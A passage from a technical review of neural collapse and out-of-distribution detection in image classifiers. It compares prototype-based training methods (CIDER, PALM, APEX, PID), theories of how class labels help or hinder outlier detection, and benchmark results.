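This shape, a regular simplex, needs C − 1 dimensions for C classes. ImageNet's thousand classes need 999, but Kim and Yoon point out that the vision transformer ViT-B has only 768 features, so its class means cannot all be equally spaced, however long it trains.

The angles are between vectors measured from the overall mean. Many networks end in a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their raw embeddings cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. Three collapsed classes could lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The raw cosines between them are 0, but subtracting the overall mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) gives cosines of −1/2 again.

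### Classes of unequal size

Real datasets often have many more examples of some classes than of others. Under cross-entropy, only a few embeddings then pull on the weight vector of a small class, while nearly the whole dataset pushes it away. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that two small classes receive almost the same push, so their weight vectors drift together and may merge. Their method avoids this by fixing the weight vectors as a regular simplex before training. In the unconstrained feature model, the embeddings then converge to the same simplex whatever the class sizes.

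Hong and Ling showed that when the head is free to learn, each class still collapses to its own mean, but the angles between the means depend on the class sizes. For datasets with one group of large classes and one group of small classes, they derived the exact threshold beyond which all the small classes share a single mean. The effect of unequal class sizes fades as the dataset grows, if the ratio of class sizes stays constant. However, *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) proves that when a ReLU keeps the features from being negative, the class means are perpendicular even if the class sizes differ.

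For contrastive training, Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, recast the question as a distance-geometry problem. Such a problem starts from a table of pairwise distances and asks for points that realise them. In their general form of the loss, each pair of inputs i and j has a weight w_ij that expresses how similar the two should be. If all weights are positive, the loss reaches its theoretical minimum exactly when

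cos(u_i, u_j) = τ log w_ij + constant

for every pair. The weights therefore define a table of target cosines, and training looks for vectors that match it.

Supervised contrastive training uses a weight of 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 for all others. The target for pairs from different classes is therefore log 0, or minus infinity, which the vectors can't reach, so they settle into a compromise. Vock and colleagues proved that the best compromise is unique apart from rotations and reflections, provided that there are at least as many dimensions as classes. In it, each class collapses to a point, and the cosine between two classes depends only on their sizes. If all classes are the same size, the points form a regular simplex; otherwise, small classes are closer together.

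The temperature, τ, strongly affects how unevenly the classes are spaced. For three large classes with sizes in the ratio 10:1:1, the loss at τ = 1 is lowest when the two smaller classes are about 62 degrees apart and each is 149 degrees from the largest. At τ = 0.1, the smaller classes are about 113 degrees apart, close to the 120 degrees between classes of equal size. On a sphere of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between the two smaller classes is 0.51 from each of them at τ = 1 and 0.83 at τ = 0.1, so a distance rule would more easily miss an outlier there at τ = 1.

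Giving pairs from different classes a small positive weight ε instead of 0 removes the dependence on class size. The target cosine between any two classes becomes 1 + τ log ε, which vectors on a sphere can reach for suitable values of τ and ε. For example, with τ = 1 and ε = 0.22, it is −0.5, and three classes form the 120-degree triangle regardless of their sizes. Vock and colleagues tested both weightings on ten synthetic classes with sizes in the ratio 1:2:…:10. Every class collapsed under both, but the classes were equally spaced only with the positive weights.

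### Where an unseen input lands

These results describe the embeddings of training images and do not determine where the encoder puts other images. In the unconstrained feature model, the embeddings are free variables and no function connects them to images, so the model cannot predict where a new image would go. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapses on its training images but not on test images, even though the test images come from the same classes.

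In the earlier triangle, with class means at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), suppose nearly all new ID images land within 0.3 of their class mean. The encoder maps one outlier to the centre (0, 0) and another to (1, 0), the mean of the first class. The outlier at the centre is at distance 1 from every mean, so a Euclidean rule flags it easily, and the softmax gives each class a probability of one third. The outlier at (1, 0) is at distance 0 from the first mean, so no rule that uses only the embedding can flag it without also flagging the most typical members of that class. Both placements are compatible with perfect neural collapse and with the same training loss, because the loss is computed without outliers.

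There is some evidence that OOD inputs lie near the centre of the embedding. Lanzillotta and colleagues studied networks that learn one task after another, and treated the classes of unseen tasks as OOD. On CIFAR-100, the means of these classes had almost no component in the class subspace, the directions along which the current class means differ. They also proved that, late in training, weight decay shrinks the part of such a mean outside this subspace towards the origin, by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that part halves about every 14,000 steps.

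However, the proof defines an OOD class as one whose mean is perpendicular to the class subspace, so it cannot show that a given outlier will meet this condition. The condition also applies only to the mean of the outliers. If outliers were spread evenly over the three corners of the triangle, their mean would be at the centre even though each one was exactly on a class mean.

Using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Kim and Yoon computed each input's squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and took the variance of those distances. In the triangle, the same calculation with squared Euclidean distances gives a variance of 0 at the centre, where the squared distances are 1, 1 and 1, and a variance of 2 at a corner, where they are 0, 3 and 3. The average variance for ID images was higher than the median variance for each outlier set, so typical outliers had a less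 distinct nearest class. Individual outliers could still land close to a class mean.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term feature collapse for that second possibility, in which the encoder maps OOD inputs into regions occupied by ID embeddings. One proposed remedy is to constrain the encoder so that the distance between two embeddings stays between two fixed positive multiples of the distance between their inputs. This prevents clearly different inputs from sharing an embedding, but it works only as well as the chosen measure of distance between inputs.

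Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) argue in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* that stronger neural collapse improves outlier detection because compact classes overlap less with outliers. Yang and colleagues expect stronger collapse to make detection worse.

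## The view that labels help outliers stand apart

Tight classes that lie far apart leave much of the embedding space empty, which should help a distance rule detect outliers. An image lands near a class if it has the features typical of that class. An image with only some of those features, or with a mixture from several classes, should land in the empty space between classes.

*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the argument with a network that is trained to classify cats and dogs and is then given a picture of a fox. Foxes resemble both, so the fox's embedding should fall between theirs. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and nearly all cats and dogs lie within 35 degrees of their own class's centre. If the two centres are 60 degrees apart, a fox halfway between them is 30 degrees from each, and a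 distance rule misses it. If the centres are 90 degrees apart, the fox is 45 degrees from each, and the rule catches it.

The embedding space has plenty of room for such gaps. If each of a hundred classes filled everything within 30 degrees of its centre on a unit sphere in 128 dimensions, together they would cover less than one part in 10³⁵ of the surface. A point chosen at random would almost certainly lie far from every class. But outliers are not random points, because the encoder places them using features it learned for the known classes. Supporting the argument therefore requires evidence about where outliers land.

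### How CIDER works

Ming and colleagues based a training method, CIDER, on this argument. As in supervised contrastive training, a small projection network maps the encoder's output to a vector of 128 numbers, and dividing this vector by its length gives a vector z of length 1. Each class c also has one prototype μ_c of length 1 as its centre.

The method treats the embeddings of a class as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart on a sphere of a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Its density is proportional to exp(μ_c·z/τ), where a smaller temperature τ means a tighter class. If all classes are equally common and equally tight, the probability that z belongs to class c is a softmax over the prototypes. The compactness loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability for the correct class c(i):

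L_comp = −(1/N) Σ over i of log [ exp(z_i·μ_c(i)/τ) / Σ over j of exp(z_i·μ_j/τ) ]

This is cross-entropy with prototypes in place of the head's weight vectors. It draws embeddings towards their own prototype, but it does little to separate classes that the network can already tell apart. Suppose there are two classes, their embeddings all sit exactly on their prototypes, and τ = 0.1, the value Ming and colleagues used. When the prototypes are 60 degrees apart, the correct class already has a probability of 0.993. Moving them to 120 degrees apart would lower the loss by less than 0.007.

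CIDER therefore adds a dispersion loss that depends only on the C prototypes:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ over i of log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ over j ≠ i of exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ) ]

In the two-class example, this loss falls from 5 to −5 as the angle grows from 60 to 120 degrees. With more classes, the exponential gives most of the weight to the closest pairs of prototypes. The total loss is L_dis + 2L_comp.

Recomputing every class mean after each training step would be slow, so CIDER keeps a moving average. Each new embedding z of class c changes the prototype to

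μ_c ← (αμ_c + (1 − α)z), rescaled to length 1

Ming and colleagues used α = 0.5 for CIFAR-100 and α = 0.95 for CIFAR-10. If z is at right angles to the prototype, these values move the prototype by 45 degrees and 3 degrees respectively. The dispersion loss affects the encoder through the embeddings just added to the running average. When the researchers adjusted the prototypes by gradient descent instead, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was about 5 points higher.

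Detection does not use the prototypes. The score is the nearest-neighbour distance, with k = 300 for CIFAR-100.

### CIDER's results

The main test used ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The outliers came from five datasets: house numbers, textures, and three collections of scenes called Places365, LSUN and iSUN. FPR95 has its usual definition.

| Training loss and detection score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | AUROC on LSUN | AUROC on Places365 |
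|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, top-class probability | 83.1% | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.742 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis distance | 80.2% | 0.795 | 0.794 | 0.739 |
| Supervised contrastive, Mahalanobis distance | 67.2% | 0.859 | 0.852 | 0.799 |
| Supervised contrastive, nearest neighbours | 60.2% | 0.861 | 0.893 | 0.776 |
| CIDER, nearest neighbours | 46.9% | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.734 |

With the same outlier score, CIDER accepted 13 percentage points fewer outliers than the supervised contrastive loss. Chance probably does not explain the difference, since results varied by about 2 points across three training runs with different random seeds. The advantage did not depend on the nearest-neighbour rule, because CIDER accepted 44.4% of outliers when Mahalanobis distance was used instead. The gap between cross-entropy and the contrastive losses is harder to interpret, because the cross-entropy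 networks trained for 200 passes through the data and the others for 500.

Ming and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to dispersion. Removing the dispersion loss lowered the average AUROC from 0.877 to 0.857 and left classification accuracy almost unchanged, at about 75%. Adding dispersion improved results on three of the five sets: LSUN, where the AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.963, textures, and house numbers. It lowered the AUROC on Places365 from 0.796 to 0.734 and slightly worsened the result on iSUN.

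They also measured three geometric properties directly on CIFAR-10's test images. Dispersion is the typical angle between two prototypes. Compactness is the typical angle between an image and its class's prototype, so a smaller value means a tighter class. Separability is how much farther outliers lie from their nearest prototype than ID images do.

| Training loss | Dispersion | Compactness | Separability |
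|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

These measurements support the claim that outliers land in empty space. The sum of CIDER's compactness and separability puts a typical outlier roughly 60 degrees from its nearest prototype, while the midpoint between two prototypes is 44 degrees from each. Outliers tend to lie away from all the classes, even farther out than the fox in the example. Tighter classes explain little of CIDER's advantage over the supervised contrastive loss, since compactness differs by less than one degree between the two.

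However, greater separability did not improve detection much on the same dataset, CIFAR-10. The supervised contrastive loss had an FPR95 of 13.7% with nearest neighbours, compared with 13.0% for CIDER, and both had an AUROC of about 0.97. Once an outlier lies beyond the ID images, moving it farther out does not change the AUROC. The remaining errors come from the few outliers that land among the classes, and an average angle barely reflects them.

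### More than one prototype per class

A single prototype suits a class whose images look alike. If a class instead contains two kinds of image, whose embeddings form groups 80 degrees apart, the best single prototype lies halfway between the groups, 40 degrees from each. An outlier whose embedding coincides with that prototype seems more typical of the class than any real member. If each group has its own prototype, the same outlier is 40 degrees from both prototypes.

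Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found signs of this problem in CIDER: some CIFAR-100 images had almost no similarity to the prototype of their own class. Their method, PALM, gives each class six prototypes p_1, …, p_6 and models its density as a weighted mixture:

density of z in class c ∝ Σ over k of w_k exp(p_k·z/τ)

The weights w_k measure how strongly an image belongs to each prototype. An algorithm computes them for each batch so that all six prototypes of a class get a similar share of the class's images, and PALM then drops the smallest of each image's six weights. One loss raises the probability of the correct class under this mixture. Another pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

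With Mahalanobis distance as the score, PALM's average FPR95 on the five CIFAR-100 outlier sets was 28.0%, compared with 40.9% for CIDER in the same study. Lu and colleagues also trained PALM without labels, which raised its FPR95 to 43.4% and lowered its AUROC from 0.938 to 0.881. These differences are direct evidence that labels help, though the unlabelled version came close to CIDER, which used every label and had an AUROC of 0.893.

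Two methods from 2026 also do without a fixed number of prototypes. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained PALM and found that 55 of its 600 prototypes almost coincided with a prototype of another, similar class, such as leopards and tigers, roses and tulips, or buses and trains. They attribute this to the rule that gives every class six prototypes, however varied its images are.

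Their method, APEX, chooses the number before training. It takes embeddings of each class's images from DINOv2, a large model pretrained without labels, and fits mixtures of Gaussians with different numbers of components. It then picks the number k that minimises the Bayesian information criterion,

(number of parameters) · ln(number of images) − 2 ln(likelihood)

The first term penalises extra components, and the second rewards a better fit. The researchers defined a collision as two prototypes with a cosine above 0.99. No prototypes collided, but the closest pair from different classes had a cosine of 0.987. At detection time, APEX also shrinks the Mahalanobis distance to classes whose prototypes are tight and well separated.

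Adaptive numbers lowered the average FPR95 from 33.4% to 30.1%, and the adjusted distance lowered it to 29.3%. The evidence for matching the number to each class is weak, because shuffling the chosen numbers among the classes still gave an FPR95 of 30.8%, and the reported variation between runs was about 1.3 points. The 33.4% also comes from the researchers' own training of PALM, and the original PALM result of 28.0% is better than APEX's.

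In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, an overlapping team (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of prototypes change during training. Their method, PID, splits a prototype in two when the images assigned to it are more than twice as spread out as is usual for the class. It later removes prototypes that lie too close to another class relative to their distance from their own. On CIFAR-100, the total rose to 726 and then fell to 168, fewer than two per class. PID had the lowest average FPR95 of these methods, 25.3%, but it required precise tuning. Lowering the splitting threshold from 2.0 to 1.9 times the usual spread gave an FPR95 of 36.7%, and increasing it to 2.1 gave 38.6%.

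The same study tested near-OOD inputs, including CIFAR-10 images shown to networks trained on CIFAR-100. There the ranking of the methods reversed:

| Method | Average FPR95 on the five far sets | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, top-class probability | 83.6% | 0.763 |
| Supervised contrastive, nearest neighbours | 60.2% | 0.759 |
| CIDER | 47.0% | 0.733 |
| PALM | 33.4% | 0.702 |
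| PID | 25.3% | 0.677 |

Each method that did better on the far sets did worse on CIFAR-10. PID had the best average AUROC over four near-OOD sets, 0.800 against 0.790 for the supervised contrastive loss. This lead came from one set of resized ImageNet pictures, on which PID reached 0.960 against 0.849. The results for the prototype methods are thus good evidence that shaping the classes helps detect clearly different images, but not that it helps detect unseen classes that resemble the known ones. Wider comparisons of training losses do not always favour the specialised ones either.

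### A graph model of what labels add

The prototype studies mostly compare different ways of using labels. Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, instead compare the same kind of training with and without labels. In their theory, labels help most with near-OOD inputs. Their example is a network trained on two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx. Without labels, a third breed may be hard to distinguish from these two, and training the network to separate the known breeds can make the third easier to detect. Labels add little for a dog, which already stands apart from the cats without them.

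The theory represents the training data as a graph. Each node is an altered view of an image. Write T(x|x̄) for the probability that altering image x̄ produces view x. Without labels, the edge between two views has a weight equal to the probability of getting both from the same image:

a(x, x′) = average over images x̄ of T(x|x̄) · T(x′|x̄)

Labels strengthen the edges between views of the same class:

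a_labelled(x, x′) = φ_u · a(x, x′) + φ_l · Σ over classes c of q_c(x) · q_c(x′)

Here q_c(x) is the average of T(x|x̄) over the images of class c, and φ_u and φ_l set the importance of the two kinds of edge. Du and colleagues put the edge weights in a matrix and rescale it so that heavily connected nodes do not dominate. A view's embedding consists of its entries in the matrix's k leading eigenvectors, again with some rescaling. They prove that a particular contrastive loss has the same solution, so a neural network can learn these embeddings without computing the enormous matrix.

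An example with four images illustrates the effect of the added edges. Images 1 and 2 belong to one class, and images 3 and 4 to another. Suppose that, without labels, each image has weight 1 with itself and 0.2 with every other image. The leading eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1), which does not distinguish the images. Every direction at right angles to it has the same eigenvalue, so the second eigenvector could be (1, −1, 0, 0), which is unrelated to the classes. If labels add 0.5 to each weight within a class, including each image's weight with itself, the second eigenvector becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), and the images in each class share a single position.

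The model places an outlier according to its similarity to the training images. An outlier equally similar to all four has a second coordinate of 0, whether or not the model was trained with labels. That is halfway between the classes if it was, but exactly where images 3 and 4 may lie if it wasn't.

To measure the benefit, Du and colleagues use a linear probe, here a linear classifier that separates ID embeddings from outlier embeddings. They derive an upper bound on its error with and without labels, and call the difference between the two bounds G. A positive G means that labels help. For N training views and M outliers, their simplified theorem states that

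G ≥ constant · φ_l/(N + M) · [1 + ‖A_OI‖² (2N² − ‖A‖²)] · ‖q‖²

- ‖A_OI‖² is the sum of the squared similarities between outliers and training views. It is larger for near outliers.
- ‖A‖² is the same sum for pairs of training views in the unlabelled graph. It is always below 2N², so the bracket is positive and grows as outliers get nearer.
- ‖q‖² measures how strongly the training views connect to the labelled images of each class.

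Labels therefore help more when outliers are close to the training data, and also when the unlabelled graph connects the training data sparsely. In simulations with three classes of 40 points, Du and colleagues doubled the similarity between outliers and training data, and G rose from 0.09 to 0.61 while the lower bound rose from 0.07 to 0.56.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. It uses the rate of change when label edges first enter the graph, so it describes a small label weight more accurately than a large one. It also assumes that the vectors q_c lie within the leading eigenvectors of the unlabelled graph and stay the same after division by the eigenvalues. Strictly, this requires eigenvalues of 1, and such a graph has one of these for each part that is disconnected from the rest. Real classes meet that condition approximately at best. The theorem's prediction is worth testing,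 but it does not guarantee that labels will help a given network.

### From linear probes to distance rules

Du and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with and without labels, then fitting a linear probe to the frozen embeddings. They trained the probe on 75% of each outlier set and tested it on the rest. Labels raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set, from 0.859 to 0.890. On house numbers, it rose only from 0.9996 to 0.9997.

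In a second version, the probe learned from 300,000 unrelated images instead of the outliers used for testing. Labels then improved the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 percentage points, to 0.677. Despite this larger gain, the detector was still weak, with an FPR95 of 91%.

Both versions gave the probe examples of outliers, so it could search all 512 features for a direction that separates the two groups and ignore everything else. A distance rule has no such examples, so the training data alone must determine which deviations matter. The probe results therefore show that the embedding contains information about outliers, but not that a distance rule can use it.

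The appendix of the same paper partly answers this objection. Du and colleagues applied a nearest-neighbour score with k = 25, which needs no outlier examples:

| Outliers | CIFAR-100 as ID: AUROC without labels | With labels | CIFAR-10 as ID: AUROC without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset (near) | 0.586 | 0.743 | 0.820 | 0.909 |
| House numbers | 0.939 | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.978 |
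| Textures | 0.617 | 0.811 | 0.783 | 0.929 |
| Places365 | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.869 | 0.927 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.579 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.928 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.755 | 0.832 | 0.932 | 0.950 |

Labels improved the AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin. These results support the general view more strongly than the probe results do, because they measure how well a distance rule works on its own. They do not support the more specific prediction that near outliers benefit most. For both ID datasets, the gain on the near set was the third largest of six. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the largest gain was on resized LSUN scenes, which count as far-OOD.

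House numbers shown to the CIFAR-100 network are the exception. Training with labels increased the share of them that the nearest-neighbour rule accepted from 27% to 55%, even though a linear probe separated these outliers almost perfectly whether or not the network was trained with labels. The embedding still contained the information needed to detect them, but distance to the training data had become a less reliable way to do so.

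## The view that labels erase what outliers differ in

In Du and colleagues' experiments, training with labels made house numbers harder for a nearest-neighbour rule to detect. Other researchers regard such losses as a normal result of label training. They argue from features that all the training classes share. Yang and colleagues gave the example of X-rays in 2025. The features that mark an image as an X-ray help a detector flag other kinds of image, but they do not help a classifier distinguish diseases.

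Suppose every training image is a chest X-ray labelled by disease. Training strengthens features that separate the diseases, while weight decay penalises the weights behind all other features. If the network drops the features that distinguish X-rays from photographs, the encoder embeds a photograph of a dog using disease features alone and may place it in the middle of a class. The argument mainly concerns far-OOD inputs, since an unseen disease may well differ from the known ones in features that training strengthens. This is compatible with the graph model's prediction that labels help most with near outliers, but it adds that labels can make far ones harder to detect.

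### A linear model

In their 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues illustrate the argument with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Each input is

x = y·a + s

where a is the direction that separates the classes and s is variation unrelated to the label. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix A, and the head multiplies the embedding Ax by a vector w. Training minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−y·wᵀAx)) + (λ/2)(‖w‖² + ‖A‖²)

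The first term is the cross-entropy loss for two classes. The second is weight decay, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A.

The output depends on x only through vᵀx, where v = Aᵀw. Any part of v at right angles to a adds noise to the output, which raises the average loss, and makes v longer, which raises the penalty. The best v is therefore a multiple of a. The penalty is then lowest if every row of A is also a multiple of a, so the encoder removes any shift at right angles to a.

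For example, let a = (1, 0), so that the first feature separates the classes. Let the second feature be brightness, which stays between −1 and 1 in training. After training, an outlier at (1, 50) has the same embedding as an ordinary input at (1, 0), so no rule that uses only the embedding can distinguish them.

This result depends on weight decay. If brightness were always 0 in training, the first term of the loss would have no effect on the weights on brightness, and without weight decay they would keep their random starting values. The derivation also requires the noise along a to be unrelated to the noise in other directions, a condition the paper does not state. If the first feature is y + n and the second is the noise n, the second does not predict the label by itself, but subtracting it from the first gives the label exactly, so keeping both helps reduce the loss.

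### Domain-sensitivity collapse

Yang and colleagues believe that something similar happens in real networks when all the training images share a visual context, such as one type of microscope or one style of photograph. They call such data single-domain and the effect domain-sensitivity collapse. CIFAR and ImageNet are not single-domain, because their classes cover so many settings that features of the setting help to predict the label. The researchers argue that with single-domain data, nearly all variance ends up in the class subspace, and both ID inputs and outliers lose most of their variation in the residual directions.

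They measure this concentration with the effective rank of the total covariance. If p_j is the share of the total variance along eigenvector v_j, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ over j of p_j log p_j)

When k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank is k. Four directions with 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 of the variance have an effective rank of 1.18. Under perfect neural collapse with C equally large classes, the effective rank is C − 1. A ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue had an effective rank of 5.2 out of 2,048 dimensions, while one trained on five types of rock had 308.

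A low effective rank does not prove that information is lost. If five directions have a variance of 1 and the other 2,043 have a variance of one millionth, the effective rank is 5.03, and erasing those 2,043 directions would only lower it to 5. Effective rank also describes only the training data, not where outliers land.

The theory therefore uses a second quantity, the energy in the residual directions, which is the average squared length of the part of an embedding that lies outside the class subspace. Write τ² for an upper limit on this energy and ε for the difference between ID inputs and outliers inside the class subspace. The theorem on nearest-neighbour scores then states, in its simplest form, that

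distance between the two score distributions ≤ ε + 4τ²

The distance on the left is the average amount the ID scores would have to move to match the distribution of the outliers' scores. If ε and τ² are both small, the rule gives outliers nearly the same scores as ID inputs.

As stated, the theorem limits only the residual energy of ID inputs, but its proof assumes that outliers have little residual energy too. The conclusion fails without that assumption. If all ID embeddings lie in a plane and the outliers lie 10 units above it, ε and τ² can both be 0 even though every outlier is at least 10 units from its nearest neighbour.

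The term 4τ² also appears to be too small. The first step of the proof bounds the change in distance by a multiple of τ, which is larger than τ² when τ is small. Suppose every ID embedding equals its class mean, and every outlier lies 0.1 from a class mean in a residual direction. Then ε = 0 and τ² = 0.01, so the theorem's bound on the difference is 0.04, but the actual difference is 0.1.

In that example the detector is also perfect, because every outlier scores 0.1 and every ID input scores 0. The theorem limits the absolute gap between the scores, but AUROC depends only on their order. A small shift can be enough to separate outliers from ID inputs if the ID inputs vary even less. In the colon classifier, the root-mean-square distance of training embeddings was 0.08 from their own class mean and 0.88 from the overall mean.

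Yang and colleagues argue that shrinkage, which practical versions of Mahalanobis distance often use, can weaken the method's apparent advantage in detecting such small shifts. Shrinkage here adds a constant r to every variance, so the residual directions contribute at most 1/r times the squared residual distance between the input and the class mean. This contribution stays small if ID inputs and outliers both have little energy in those directions. They do not claim that every scoring rule would miss the signal.

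### An information-theoretic version

The 2025 paper describes the problem as domain feature collapse and explains it with mutual information. The mutual information I(u; v) is the number of bits one learns about v, on average, by observing u, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. The paper divides an input x into domain features x_d, such as the marks of an X-ray machine, and class features x_y, which determine the label y and are independent of x_d. It then treats training as an information bottleneck, an idealised process that chooses the embedding z to minimise

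I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

The first term raises the loss for every bit z keeps about the input, and the second lowers it for every bit about the label. According to the theorem, if z keeps everything relevant to the label and minimises this loss, then I(x_d; z) = 0.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, and half the images in each are dark. An embedding that records only the class has a loss of 1 − β. One that also records whether the image is dark has a loss of 2 − β, because the additional bit adds 1 to the loss and does not help predict the label. Minimizing the bottleneck loss therefore removes that bit.

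Real training does not minimise this loss, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur. For partial compression they use Fano's inequality, which links mutual information to error rates. If half of a detector's inputs come from outside the domain and the embedding contains I bits about which half an input belongs to, the error rate e must satisfy

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

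With I = 0.1, at least 32% of the decisions are wrong. Under this inequality, a low error rate proves that the embedding contains the information, but a detector may have a high error rate only because it uses that information badly. The researchers accept this and note that their experiments do not measure mutual information directly.

The theorem also concerns only the training distribution, while outlier detection depends on how the network embeds inputs from outside it. Suppose a domain feature x_d stays between 0 and 1 in training, and the network computes max(0, x_d − 10) as one entry of the embedding. That entry is 0 for every training image, so it adds nothing to I(x_d; z) and does not increase the loss. For an outlier with x_d = 50, the entry is 40. An embedding can therefore satisfy the theorem exactly and still place outliers far from the training data.

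### Shrinking or erasing

Whether a distance rule can still detect an outlier depends on whether training shrinks the relevant direction or erases it. Consider a single residual direction in which ID inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and outliers have a shift of 10:

| Effect of training | ID standard deviation | Outlier shift | Squared Mahalanobis distance | The same with 0.01 added to the variance |
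|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 100 | 99 |
| Scales both by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Scales ID variation by 0.01 and the outlier shift by 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | 99 |
| Scales both by 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, using a pseudoinverse | 0 |

Scaling a direction by 0.01 does not change the exact Mahalanobis distance, because the outlier's squared deviation divided by the variance is still 0.1²/0.01² = 100. Adding 0.01 to the variance reduces this to 0.1²/(0.0001 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If the class subspace has five dimensions, it contributes about 5 to the score of an ordinary ID input, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. That variation would hide an extra 0.99 but not an extra 100. Scaling by 0 gives outliers and ID inputs the same value in this direction, so no choice of weights can recover the difference.

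The third row is possible because a neural network is nonlinear, so it can shrink ID variation and outlier shifts by different factors. Outliers can then become easier to detect even as the variance of the training data falls.

Experiments mostly suggest that training with class labels shrinks the features irrelevant to those labels without erasing them. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained networks to classify one of these features and used linear probes to measure how well the embeddings encoded the other two. The probes recovered those two less accurately than from an untrained network, but more accurately than chance.

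They also tested pairs of features that predicted the label equally well. When shape and colour were perfectly correlated, the network relied mainly on colour, and in some layers the probe recovered shape less well than before training. Label training can thus suppress even a predictive feature if another predicts the label equally well. An unseen class that differs from the known ones only in shape could then be hard to detect.

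Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for differences that survive neural collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until the embeddings formed five tight clusters. They then split each cluster in two without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier assigned more than 93% of test images to the correct original class, about as many as a network trained with all ten labels. The two halves of a cluster were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

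The tiny variation left within each cluster was therefore enough to tell aeroplanes from dogs, although the labels gave no reason to separate them. But this case is easier than that of a domain feature, because the network still had to distinguish aeroplanes from ships and dogs from cats, and so needed features of both. A feature that is constant across the training set lacks even that indirect use. Hermann and Lampinen's irrelevant features also varied in training.

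*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) provides evidence from actual outliers. A classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only the nine highest-variance directions of a 512-dimensional embedding, and 20.5% using the other 503. Those low-variance directions contributed little to classification, but outliers varied more along them than ID inputs did. Zöngür et al. (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, go further and argue that training largely leaves alone the directions that matter little for classification. In Ren and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, however, outliers looked like ID images along the low-variance directions.

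### The single-domain benchmarks

Yang and colleagues tested their 2026 theory on eight datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. They withheld about a third of the classes in each and trained a ResNet-50 on the rest, starting from weights trained on ImageNet. The withheld classes served as outliers from the same domain. Out-of-domain outliers came from eight other datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes and chest X-rays. The researchers repeated every experiment with five different choices of withheld classes.

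They also proposed a remedy, teacher-guided training, which uses DINOv2 as a fixed "teacher":

1. Compute the teacher's embedding of each training image and subtract the overall mean.
2. Remove the part that lies along the directions in which the teacher's class means differ, leaving a residual t.
3. Attach a small extra network h to the classifier, and train it to predict t from the classifier's own embedding z.
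4. Discard the teacher and the extra network after training.

The training loss is

cross-entropy + 1 − cos(h(z), t)

The classifier can lower the second term only by keeping differences between images of the same class. The method needs no outliers and adds no computation after training.

The next table shows the average results. It uses the reversed form of FPR95, which is the share of ID inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of outliers.

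| Training | Detection score | FPR95, out-of-domain | FPR95, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Mahalanobis distance | 25.55% | 70.12% |
| Cross-entropy | Nearest neighbours | 34.98% | 70.28% |
| Supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 32.02% | 80.76% |
| Supervised contrastive | Nearest neighbours | 44.39% | 64.68% |
| Teacher-guided | Mahalanobis distance | 13.94% | 59.07% |
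| Teacher-guided | Nearest neighbours | 22.71% | 68.39% |
| None (frozen teacher) | Mahalanobis distance | 1.09% | 81.21% |

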